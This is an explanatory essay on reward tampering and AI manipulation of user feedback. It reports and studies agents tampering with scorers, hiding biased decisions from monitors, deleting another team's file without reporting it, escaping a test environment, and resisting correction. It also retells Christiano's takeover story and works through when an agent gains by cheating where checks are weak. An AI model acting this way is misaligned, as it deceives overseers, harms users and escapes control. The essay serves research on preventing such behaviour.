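### Paths from an action to its score

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) analyses this kind of influence with causal influence diagrams. The points in such a diagram stand for the agent's decisions, its rewards and relevant facts about the world, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first can affect the second. An agent can gain reward by influencing a fact only if that fact lies on a path of arrows from one of its decisions to a reward.

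The agent can have something to gain only if there is such a path. Even then, the diagram doesn't show how much it could gain or whether it is capable of doing so.

In the television shop, the assistant's words affect which set the buyer orders and receives, and that set affects the buyer's rating. The developer wants to reward the assistant for affecting the rating in this way. But the assistant's words also affect what the buyer believes about televisions and wants from one, and its actions can affect the records the developer uses to calculate the reward.

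| Path to the score | Television example | How a developer could cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Through the real outcome | The assistant recommends C, and a set with 8K arrives | This path should stay |
| Through the evaluator's beliefs and wants | The assistant persuades the owner of a 4K set that 8K is pointless | Ask someone who took no part in the conversation |
| Through the record | The assistant talks the owner out of a return, so the log shows none | Use a measurement the assistant can't affect |

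Foresight feedback is given before the set arrives, so the agent can't affect its score through the real outcome. Waiting makes that possible but leaves the agent's other ways of affecting the score in place, and training reinforces any of them that raise it. Hindsight simulation removes one unwanted influence by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Cursor's coding agent used a version of another, affecting what was recorded, when it avoided actions that could be scored.

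Harm that occurs after the hindsight horizon has no path to the score, so nothing in training discourages it.

### Changing what the user believes

When none of the three televisions has 8K, honest advice scores 0 and a false promise leads to a rating of −1 after delivery. But the assistant may be able to keep talking. Suppose it tells disappointed buyers that nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K, and a share m of them come to agree and give a rating of 1. The average rating is then

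m − (1 − m) = 2m − 1

Lying benefits the assistant if it can win over more than half of the buyers after delivery. With early ratings, the promise alone was enough. Delaying the ratings therefore makes persuasion harder but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

The human study by Liang and colleagues didn't test this, because the assistants couldn't speak to participants after they learned what they had bought. Buyers might also persuade themselves that they chose well, since people tend to defend choices they have already made. Participants in that study still lowered their ratings sharply, but they had spent no money and so had little reason to defend their choices. Someone who has followed an assistant's advice for a year and told friends about it might be more reluctant to admit a mistake.

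The Claude users who adopted false beliefs and still approved of the conversations are the closest evidence from ordinary use.

### Changing what the user wants

Learning the facts may not reverse a changed preference as it would a false belief about a television. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned to soothe her worries about her health because this earns more reward than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly but content, and she sincerely approves of a result that would have horrified her at the start.

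To analyse such cases, Carroll and colleagues model a person whose preferences, beliefs and emotions change over time, and give each state of mind its own way of scoring the agent's actions. In one example, an agent can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores each exposure at −100, but a single exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, exposing Bob at every step has a negative total under his initial scoring and a positive total under his later scoring.

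| Number of exposures | Bob scores each step as it happens | Bob scores every step at the end | Bob's original preferences score every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | −300 |
| 6 | 400 | 600 | −600 |

Scoring at the end corresponds to hindsight feedback. It is appealing because people often understand their interests better later on. But it rewards the agent for changing Bob from the first exposure, because only the earlier Bob objected and his view no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues call this "carte blanche" for influence. They see ordinary RLHF as similar, because annotators judge an answer after it has influenced them.

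Using Bob's original preferences removes the reward for converting him, but it can also prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons. If a user starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a therapy chatbot rewarded by the user's original standards would encourage those patterns, even if the user would later have questioned them.

A compromise is to score the agent by the preferences the person would have had without its influence. Everitt and colleagues describe a related design that bases the agent's reward on what the user would have asked for if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless course of action. The agent then gains nothing by manipulating the actual user. But this requires estimating what the unmanipulated user would have wanted, and a tutor gets no credit for helping a student develop better judgment.

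The most cautious option Carroll and colleagues consider allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no AI system. In Bob's case, the system can pass this test only by doing nothing. They compared eight objectives and found that each either allowed undesirable influence or was too restrictive to be useful. Their mathematics also gives no way to distinguish manipulation from education. If the same numbers described a student who disliked classical music until a teacher introduced it, many people would approve of the influence.

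A developer can still block some of the simpler cases. The shop could record the buyer's requirements before the conversation begins. Someone who never spoke to the assistant, and so hasn't heard that 8K is pointless, could then compare them with the delivered television. This protects against changed beliefs better than against changed wants, because a stranger can check a television's resolution but can't decide whether Alice should value her health above her peace of mind.

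### Harm after the horizon

An agent can also raise its score without influencing anyone, by acting in ways that cause problems only after the developer stops tracking outcomes. The agent doesn't need to plan this. If a shop follows purchases for 30 days, training favours recommending a television that fails on day 40 over a reliable one with a slightly duller picture.

A longer horizon would reveal that fault, but Carroll and colleagues show that it also gives an agent time for kinds of influence that take many steps, and gives slow influence time to make up for lower ratings at the start. They prove a general version of this for simple cases in which an agent can permanently change a person's preferences. If the changed person would give higher average ratings in the long run than the agent could get by leaving the person alone, changing them becomes the best strategy once the horizon is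 long enough.

Their examples show that planning further ahead can either remove or create an incentive to influence people. Clickbait is worthwhile for a recommendation system that plans one step ahead, but not for one that plans far enough ahead to account for users losing trust. If Bob scores each step as it happens, converting him is worthwhile only when the agent plans at least three steps ahead.

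The same thing can happen to Alice. Suppose she rates her assistant every month, and its reward is the sum of her ratings up to the horizon. The assistant can offer a sensible plan, a crash diet that works until she regains the weight in month four, or months of reassurance that she needn't worry about her health. She finds the reassurance unhelpful at first but eventually believes it.

| Approach | Monthly ratings | Total after 4 months | Total after 8 months |
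|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible plan | 2 every month | 8 | 16 |
| Crash diet | 4 for three months, then 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Reassurance | 1 for four months, then 5 | 4 | 24 |

With a four-month horizon, training favours the crash diet. Doubling the horizon removes that cheat, but reassurance then earns the highest reward. The sensible plan doesn't earn the highest reward at any horizon in between.

Suppose Alice's neglected health problem makes her seriously ill from month 25, and her ratings of the reassuring assistant fall to −10. The sensible plan then has the highest total from month 29. A developer would have to follow Alice for nearly two and a half years to reward the right advice, and Alice would have to connect the illness with what the assistant told her.

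Reassurance is a form of multi-step reward hacking, in which several actions earn undeserved reward only in combination. Each reassuring message in the first four months earns less than sensible advice would, so an agent rewarded only for the current month would have no reason to start reassuring. This is one argument for not rewarding agents for later results.

Another partial remedy is to make the follow-up period unpredictable. Suppose a cheat gains 3 points in the first year and causes harm worth 10 points in month 13. If the developer stops looking after 12 months, the cheat scores +3. If the developer follows a random 5% of cases for two years and multiplies any second-year result by 20, it averages

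3 − 0.05 × 20 × 10 = −7

which is its true value over two years. This is the same reweighting that lets a client score an adviser on options the client rarely tries. It makes the scores noisier in the same way, and the corrected ones arrive a year later. Harm in year three still goes unpunished.

### Altering the rule or the evidence

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can corrupt a score. It can change the rule that turns information into a reward, or it can change the information the rule receives. In the shop, the rule might be a program that counts returns, and the information is the returns log.

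A small grid world illustrates changes to the reward rule. The agent should push diamonds into a goal area, but the initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks instead. Visiting the user corrects the rule, but the agent can also change it by standing on certain squares. An ordinary reward-maximising agent changes the rule to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

One remedy is for the agent to evaluate every plan with its current rule, so that a plan can't look better merely because it changes the rule. If the agent expects a corrected rule to change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, because a correction would interfere with its current aim. But if it plans as though it will always follow the current rule, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it may receive the correction and go on to collect diamonds as intended.

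These results depend on assumptions that may fail outside a grid, for example that the rule affects only the agent's reward. If other people can see the rule and respond to it, the agent may have a new reason to change it.

Even if the scoring rule is protected, an agent may be able to change the information the rule receives. An agent that can edit a shop's returns log, for example, can change the count of returns without touching the program that counts them. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping records and tests beyond the agent's reach and comparing them with evidence from elsewhere. The shop could check its log against the warehouse's stock. Each extra source helps only if it is harder for the agent to influence than the first.

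### How often agents cheat on their tests

Coding agents offer the best measurements of this problem, because a program can often record both the agent's actions and the official result. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, and it includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, achieving a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it.

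| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The difference between the top and bottom scores is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

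The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model must find a hidden code in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to break the rules. Some searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the task. In one evaluation that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model tried to reach AISI's infrastructure from an outside service and set off a security alert. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter as well as ability.

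Asking the models whether they had cheated was an unreliable check. They didn't consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often left it out of their written reasoning too. AISI relied instead on an automated monitor and on staff who read the transcripts, and says, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating inflated its published results. The monitor may miss some cases, so its counts are minimum estimates.

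Other studies show how much the situation matters. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win at chess against a program they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the game's software in 88% of its runs and never won a normal game. The older o1-preview tried to interfere in 36% of 123 runs. Because cheating is the only way to get the reward in an impossible task, these rates are little evidence of how often agents cheat on tasks they can complete honestly.

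An agent can also make a test meaningless without altering it. NIST, the American standards agency, found that some agents solved tasks using information they weren't supposed to have, including on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software faults. People confirmed every case NIST reported, though the agency's search tool could have missed others.

Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, 33% cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem (70%, against 32% of those that had seen an empty record).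 A developer who catches a cheat should therefore remove it from any record that other agents can read.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the agents had been communicating and collaborating beforehand. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in which they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

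Most of these studies depend on people or models recognising a cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead builds detectable shortcuts into coding tasks, so that a program can count how often agents take them. The counts are reliable for the planted shortcuts, but they leave out any that the designers didn't anticipate.

Users notice some cheating themselves. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, including 45 of tampering with tests and 87 of faking a measurement. The reports are unverified, and they can't show how often agents misbehave because the total number of tasks is unknown.

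All these measurements concern checks on software and other computer tasks, where the result usually arrives within minutes or hours. They show that agents sometimes interfere with an outcome signal, and that the best models do this far less often than the worst. They don't measure whether an adviser would influence a customer's rating six months later.

### Christiano's story about better and better records

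In 2021, Paul Christiano published a fictional account of what might happen if developers kept correcting such failures in the obvious way. It begins with AI systems running factories, managing investments and designing weapons. People understand what the systems are doing at first, but the work becomes too complicated for anyone to judge a factory design or an investment argument by reading it, so people judge by results. They check whether their accounts grow, whether customers like the products and whether cities survive simulated wars.

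Some recorded outcomes turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, which looks profitable until the client tries to withdraw the money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report excellent earnings that aren't backed by any revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it and make everything look fine.

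People discover these failures months later and fix them. They give the financial adviser a large penalty when a fraud comes to light, recalculate rewards when an audit is corrected, and use satellites to check the city. The systems learn to treat early results as clues to the real goal, which now includes making sure nothing looks suspicious next year. Developers then add more sensors, audit the auditors and watch for threats against them.

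For a long time this works. People become healthier and richer, and new regulations and treaties seem to keep them safe. But AI systems now design the regulations, build the sensors and maintain the communications, and people know only that nobody reports any trouble. They are frightened, but no country can stop alone without falling behind its rivals. People train other AI systems to warn them of danger, and at first the warnings lead to real improvements. Eventually nobody can tell a sound warning from a false one, because a system trained to be sceptical always reports a problem that it can't demonstrate in terms people understand.

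In the end, the machines take control of the sensors and stop or kill anyone who might intervene, and the records show a perfect world. Each machine has done its task, because it was trained to produce outcomes that people would judge good in hindsight, and a false record satisfies that aim as well as a good outcome does.

### Premises and replies

Christiano didn't consider this the most likely future. He expected the technical problem to be somewhat easier than in the story, society to respond less competently, and people to have more time to find solutions. He also thought it fairly unlikely that AI systems would learn exactly the aim their training rewarded. A system with some other aim might behave well until it could seize power, which would lead to a different and probably earlier failure.

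The story also requires people to lose the ability to understand what the systems do, and Christiano gives some reasons to expect this in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. There would be many AI systems, thinking quickly and drawing on far more data about their fields than any person has seen. People now have to understand a new field themselves to apply AI to it, but AI could take over both the learning and the application.

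Some readers of the story doubted this. One argued that computer systems are already enormously complicated, yet someone understands each layer. Another objected that a car is still a box with wheels and an engine, so a design system could hardly hide a weapon in one by accident, especially if independent suppliers made the parts. Christiano agreed that the key question was how well people would understand their machines. He worried that they might understand them only as they understand an ecosystem, through reports on how well it is doing, while the machines themselves understood the details.

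Another reader asked why an inspection system couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that it could, if people could follow its demonstration. The story works only if the plan doesn't look clearly bad even after someone has pointed out every danger, perhaps because testing it would be too expensive. He also thought AI systems might help negotiate an international agreement to stop, or might solve the technical problem in time.

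The most practical reply is that real users and independent checks already catch a lot. Programmers run the code, clients try to withdraw their money, and AISI's staff read transcripts. This is consistent with Christiano's story, in which people catch all the early frauds. The disagreement is over whether the checks will keep improving faster than the agents' ability to predict them.

A high detection rate may not prevent cheating if an agent can tell when it is unlikely to be caught. Suppose an agent gains 1 point from a successful cheat and loses 10 if it is caught, so cheating is worthwhile only when the chance of being caught is below about 9%. Of 1,000 opportunities, 950 carry a 99% chance of detection and 50 carry a 2% chance. If the agent couldn't tell the two kinds apart, it would face an average detection rate of about 94% and would do best never to cheat. If it could, it would cheat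 50 times and be caught about once. The developer would see about one incident in 1,000 tasks and might conclude that training had nearly solved the problem.

A larger penalty makes little difference here. If the penalty were −40 instead of −10, cheating on the 50 poorly guarded opportunities would still earn 0.18 points each on average (0.98 − 0.02 × 40). The developer would do better to find the weak spots, for example by planting shortcuts that look unguarded but aren't, as Efroni does in coding tasks. This works as long as the agent can't tell a planted shortcut from one that is really unguarded.

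## The case for judging plans before their results

Even with added checks, an agent's reward still depends on later results, so an agent that finds a weak spot in the checks gains from it. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed removing that dependence with a method called MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"). Training rewards each step without counting its later results, and an overseer accounts for the long term by forecasting how useful the step will be.

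MONA targets multi-step reward hacking. It doesn't address single-step hacking, in which a chatbot earns a high reward with one bad action, such as flattering the user. Farquhar and colleagues argue that people can judge individual steps more easily than long strategies, so a system that can cheat only within one step is easier to supervise.

### The two objectives

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a in situation s that maximises

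r(s₀, a₀) + expected value of [γr(s₁, a₁) + γ²r(s₂, a₂) + …]

MONA removes everything in the brackets and adds a forecast:

rᴵ(s₀, a₀) + rᴬ(s₀, a₀)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can ask the agent for reasons or spend weeks on research, but must not look at what the action led to.

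With Alice's health assistant, reassurance earned the highest total rating over eight months because she gradually stopped minding her bad diet. Suppose a dietitian now oversees the assistant and sees no lasting benefit in either reassurance or a crash diet.

| Approach | Alice's rating in month 1 | Her ratings in months 2 to 8 | Dietitian's forecast | Ordinary total | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
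| Sensible plan | 2 | 14 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Crash diet | 4 | 8 | 0 | 12 | 4 |
| Reassurance | 1 | 23 | 0 | 24 | 1 |

Ordinary training favours reassurance, training on the first month's rating alone would favour the crash diet, and MONA favours the sensible plan. But if the dietitian's forecasts accurately predicted Alice's ratings, reassurance would get a forecast of 23 and MONA would favour it too. The forecasts therefore have to reflect what the overseer considers good for Alice.

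MONA can in principle match ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the overseer's approval of each step equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, the agent earns at least as much as the expert, and is optimal if the expert is. However, real overseers will seldom forecast the expert's reward that accurately.

### What each agent has a reason to control

The main theorem in *MONA* uses the causal influence diagrams from the previous section. An agent has a control incentive on everything along a path of arrows from its decision to a reward in its objective.

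Under ordinary training, an action affects the next situation and, through it, all later ones. The rewards from all these situations count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later situation and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only the immediate situation, the immediate reward and the approval. Its action still affects later rewards, but they are not part of its objective, so it gains nothing by preparing a later cheat.

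The approval remains on that list, so the agent can still gain by convincing the overseer that a bad action will turn out well. The theorem also covers only the incentives that training creates. An agent could find by chance a multi-step cheat in which each step looks good, or pursue one because of a goal it acquired elsewhere.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings they had designed to contain a multi-step cheat. In each, the MONA agent and the ordinary agent received the same rewards, but only the ordinary agent's earlier steps got credit for later rewards.

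In the first experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program earned reward for passing those tests, with a small penalty for length. The ordinary agent learned to write one trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list already in order and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. It earned more reward than the MONA agent but did worse on independent tests. Training did not push the MONA agent toward easy tests, because the test-writing step got no reward when the program later passed them.

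In the second, the model summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers wanted it to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. But they built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

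The ordinary agent beat that limit without alerting the monitor. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, which showed that nationality was affecting its decisions. The MONA agent scored close to 0.4 with or without the change. In one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid its use of nationality, so the monitor's penalty probably didn't cause the concealment.

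The third setting was a small grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was meant to score once. It could score twice by first blocking the camera with a box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the published data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none, and that 99.9% of the MONA agent's attempts were as intended. MONA also removed the cheat from an agent that had already learned it.

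In the grid experiment, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Looking further ahead helped when the overseer's forecasts were noisy, but it also made cheating more common. A developer can therefore compromise between MONA and ordinary training, but the best number of steps depends on how many the cheat takes, which the developer usually won't know.

Another setting, in which two bidders could have colluded across a series of auctions, gave no clear result because ordinary training didn't produce lasting collusion for MONA to prevent.

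### When approval came from results

Another experiment with the loan task bears directly on hindsight feedback. Farquhar and colleagues kept the one-step training and compared two sources of approval for the summary. In one version, a language model read and judged the summary. In the other, a frozen model, which training no longer changed, used the summary to make the loan decision, and the score of that decision became the approval.

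When approval was based on the result, reward hacking returned, and the applicant's nationality again affected the decisions. One-step training stops an agent from coordinating with its later steps, but the agent can still learn how a fixed model responds to what it writes.

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to form the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| What the overseer does | Main weakness |
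|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Rejects steps that only the agent could build on |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Rejects good steps that the overseer doesn't understand |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high score without revealing that it comes from a cheat |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and scores the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a cheat |
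| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Incentives are close to those of ordinary training |
| Lets the agent finish the task for real | This is ordinary training |

They expect that predicting a step's usefulness will often be the right choice, and their main experiments used that kind of approval. They haven't yet compared all six in a realistic setting.

### Whether this applies to hindsight simulation

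*MONA* mentions the work of Liang and colleagues and cites the loan result as a concrete example of how hindsight feedback can fail. Farquhar and colleagues think it is safer to keep foresight feedback for future systems with superhuman abilities. They suggest dealing with single-step hacking through scalable oversight, which covers methods that help people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided.

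Hindsight simulation shares this weakness because the simulated buyer has to read the conversation, even if the simulator doesn't. An assistant could learn phrases that steer this particular buyer but mean nothing to the evaluator.

The loan result is less worrying for the marketplace because the two tasks reward different things. The loan task's score rewarded what the researchers had forbidden, whereas the marketplace reward mostly rises when the buyer gets a suitable product. Covert steering towards suitable products does less harm, but it becomes dangerous when the simulator overrates a product or leaves out a harm.

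The other difference is that Liang and colleagues' evaluator reads the conversation as well as the outcome, and can object to how the assistant won the sale. In the loan experiment, the decision's score was used directly as the approval. But an evaluator offers no protection against influence they can't recognise. The loan monitor also read the summaries and noticed nothing wrong. An evaluator with outcome bias might also excuse pressure that led to a good purchase.

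In Liang and colleagues' study, the assistant trained on hindsight served real people better, so it can't have learned mainly tricks that work only on simulated buyers. A more direct test would be to make the simulator overrate one product, then check whether the assistant learns to sell it in ways evaluators fail to notice.

### Which failure matters more

MONA doesn't fix the false claim about television B. An overseer who believes the claim will approve it, as would someone giving an ordinary early rating, whereas a rating given after the television arrives corrects the mistake. In Alice's case, a dietitian who judges the advice in advance does better than later ratings, which reward the assistant for changing her standards.

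The choice therefore depends on whether the agent can more easily mislead an overseer about one step or corrupt the outcome over many steps. Hindsight works better for a product feature that a buyer can check within a day, but the case for foresight is stronger when advice gradually changes what a person wants or when an agent can edit its own records.

Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA may also reduce performance. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. But when the reward is imperfect, a surprising strategy may be brilliant or a cheat, and people may not be able to tell which.

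*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) suggests what one-step training might lose. On a multi-turn programming task, training on the total reward raised that total by 0.331, while the average quality score of individual steps fell by 0.097. Scoring each step separately would have missed the improvement. A multi-step cheat could produce the same pattern, though, so the two numbers alone don't show whether the improvement was genuine.

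In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on current systems, because developers could still notice reward hacking and correct it. They recommended better monitoring first. Since then, the OpenAI agents described in the previous section have searched together for ways to deceive a scorer, so multi-step cheating is already a concern.

### Process supervision and decoupled approval

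Both sides of this dispute draw on older ideas. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes between supervising outcomes, by training a system on how well its results turn out, and supervising process, by checking that each part of the work is sound. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan. They couldn't have launched thousands of telescopes and kept the design that did best.

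Ought, a research organisation, gives two reasons to supervise an AI system's process rather than its outcomes. Supervising process can guide work whose results take decades to arrive, such as policy, and it gives the system no outcome measure to game. But Ought also expects constant pressure to train on outcomes, because a developer can nearly always improve any single measure by training the whole system on it. A commenter on Ought's post found it plausible that people should spend their limited time specifying the outcome better instead of supervising complicated processes.

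Rewarding good steps isn't enough by itself. In the loan and programming experiments, the ordinary agents also received a reward for each step. They still cheated, because training credited the first step with the second step's reward.

Decoupled approval is meant for agents that can tamper with their feedback. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), the agent picks two actions independently in each situation. It carries out one and asks the supervisor about the other, and training uses only the supervisor's answer.

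Suppose an agent works half the time and tampers with its feedback the other half. Working deserves an approval of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever feedback the agent receives. With ordinary feedback, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time regardless of which action it asks about, so tampering adds an average of 5 to the feedback on either action. Working then scores 6 and tampering scores 5, which preserves the correct difference of 1.

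The researchers tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collected apples and could falsify its feedback by moving certain blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary training with a reward the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

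One-step approval removed most of the tampering because the agent no longer went looking for the blocks, though it still moved them when it passed close by. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from it.

The guarantee holds only if tampering raises the feedback on every action equally, an assumption that Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. Persuasion often violates this assumption. An assistant that convinces a user that 8K is pointless raises the user's approval of 4K recommendations in particular. The approval in these experiments also came from a network trained on the true reward, so it was far more accurate than a person's would be.

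### Tests with less reliable overseers

Heath replaced the ideal overseer in the camera grid with two simple classifiers. One predicted the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

This is weak evidence that MONA works with a poor overseer, because an agent that rarely completes the task has little chance to cheat. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most configurations were run only once. The classifiers were also trained on examples of the cheat, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognise the cheat.

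Single-step hacking remains a practical problem. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model on one reply at a time against a reward model. The reward kept rising while performance on a separate test, MindEval, improved and then declined. Training over whole conversations produced some of the same tricks, such as stacking several questions in one reply.

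Good step-by-step judgments also take a lot of work. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, notes that accurate rewards for individual steps require expertise and careful annotation, and that each added reward gives the agent something else to exploit. Some developers avoid the annotation work by deriving step rewards from results. *ProCredit* (2026), for example, runs a task's acceptance checks partway through an attempt and credits each turn with the change in progress. This is efficient, but Farquhar and colleagues warn against it because it makes approval depend on outcomes again.

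### Using outcomes on the overseer instead of the agent

A developer could combine the two approaches by scoring the overseer's forecasts against results while rewarding the agent only for approval. An overseer who believes the assistant's promises about sets like B would get poor Brier scores. After enough deliveries, the overseer learns to discount such promises and stops approving those sets. Results therefore affect the agent's reward indirectly, through lessons the overseer can apply to new cases.

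The danger is that the overseer learns from outcomes the agent has influenced. A dietitian whose score depends on predicting Alice's ratings would learn to give reassurance its 23 points. If a developer repeatedly retrains an automated overseer on the agent's own results, the process gradually becomes ordinary outcome training. It would be safer to train the overseer on plans the agent didn't write and on results someone else measured, such as those from a medical examination, though the overseer would then know less about tricks that only the agent uses.

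Ought describes another combination for a business adviser. People first approve several plans that look about equally good, and a model that predicts long-term results then chooses among them. This limits the effect of the predictor's errors, especially when it has few plans to choose from. Suppose 1% of the plans that people approve contain a hidden harm, and the predictor always picks one of those if it can. It would then pick a harmful plan about 4% of the time when choosing from four plans and about 63% of the time when choosing from 100.

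Developers can also keep outcomes out of training and use them only to decide whether to release a system. An experiment by Uesato and colleagues illustrates the benefit. They built a detector that caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before. When they used the same detector to penalize a new agent during training, the agent learned to get past it and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. They suggest using a detector to decide whether to deploy a system. The developer of Alice's assistant could have doctors examine a random sample of users after three years and withdraw the assistant if the users' health had suffered, without ever using the findings as a reward.
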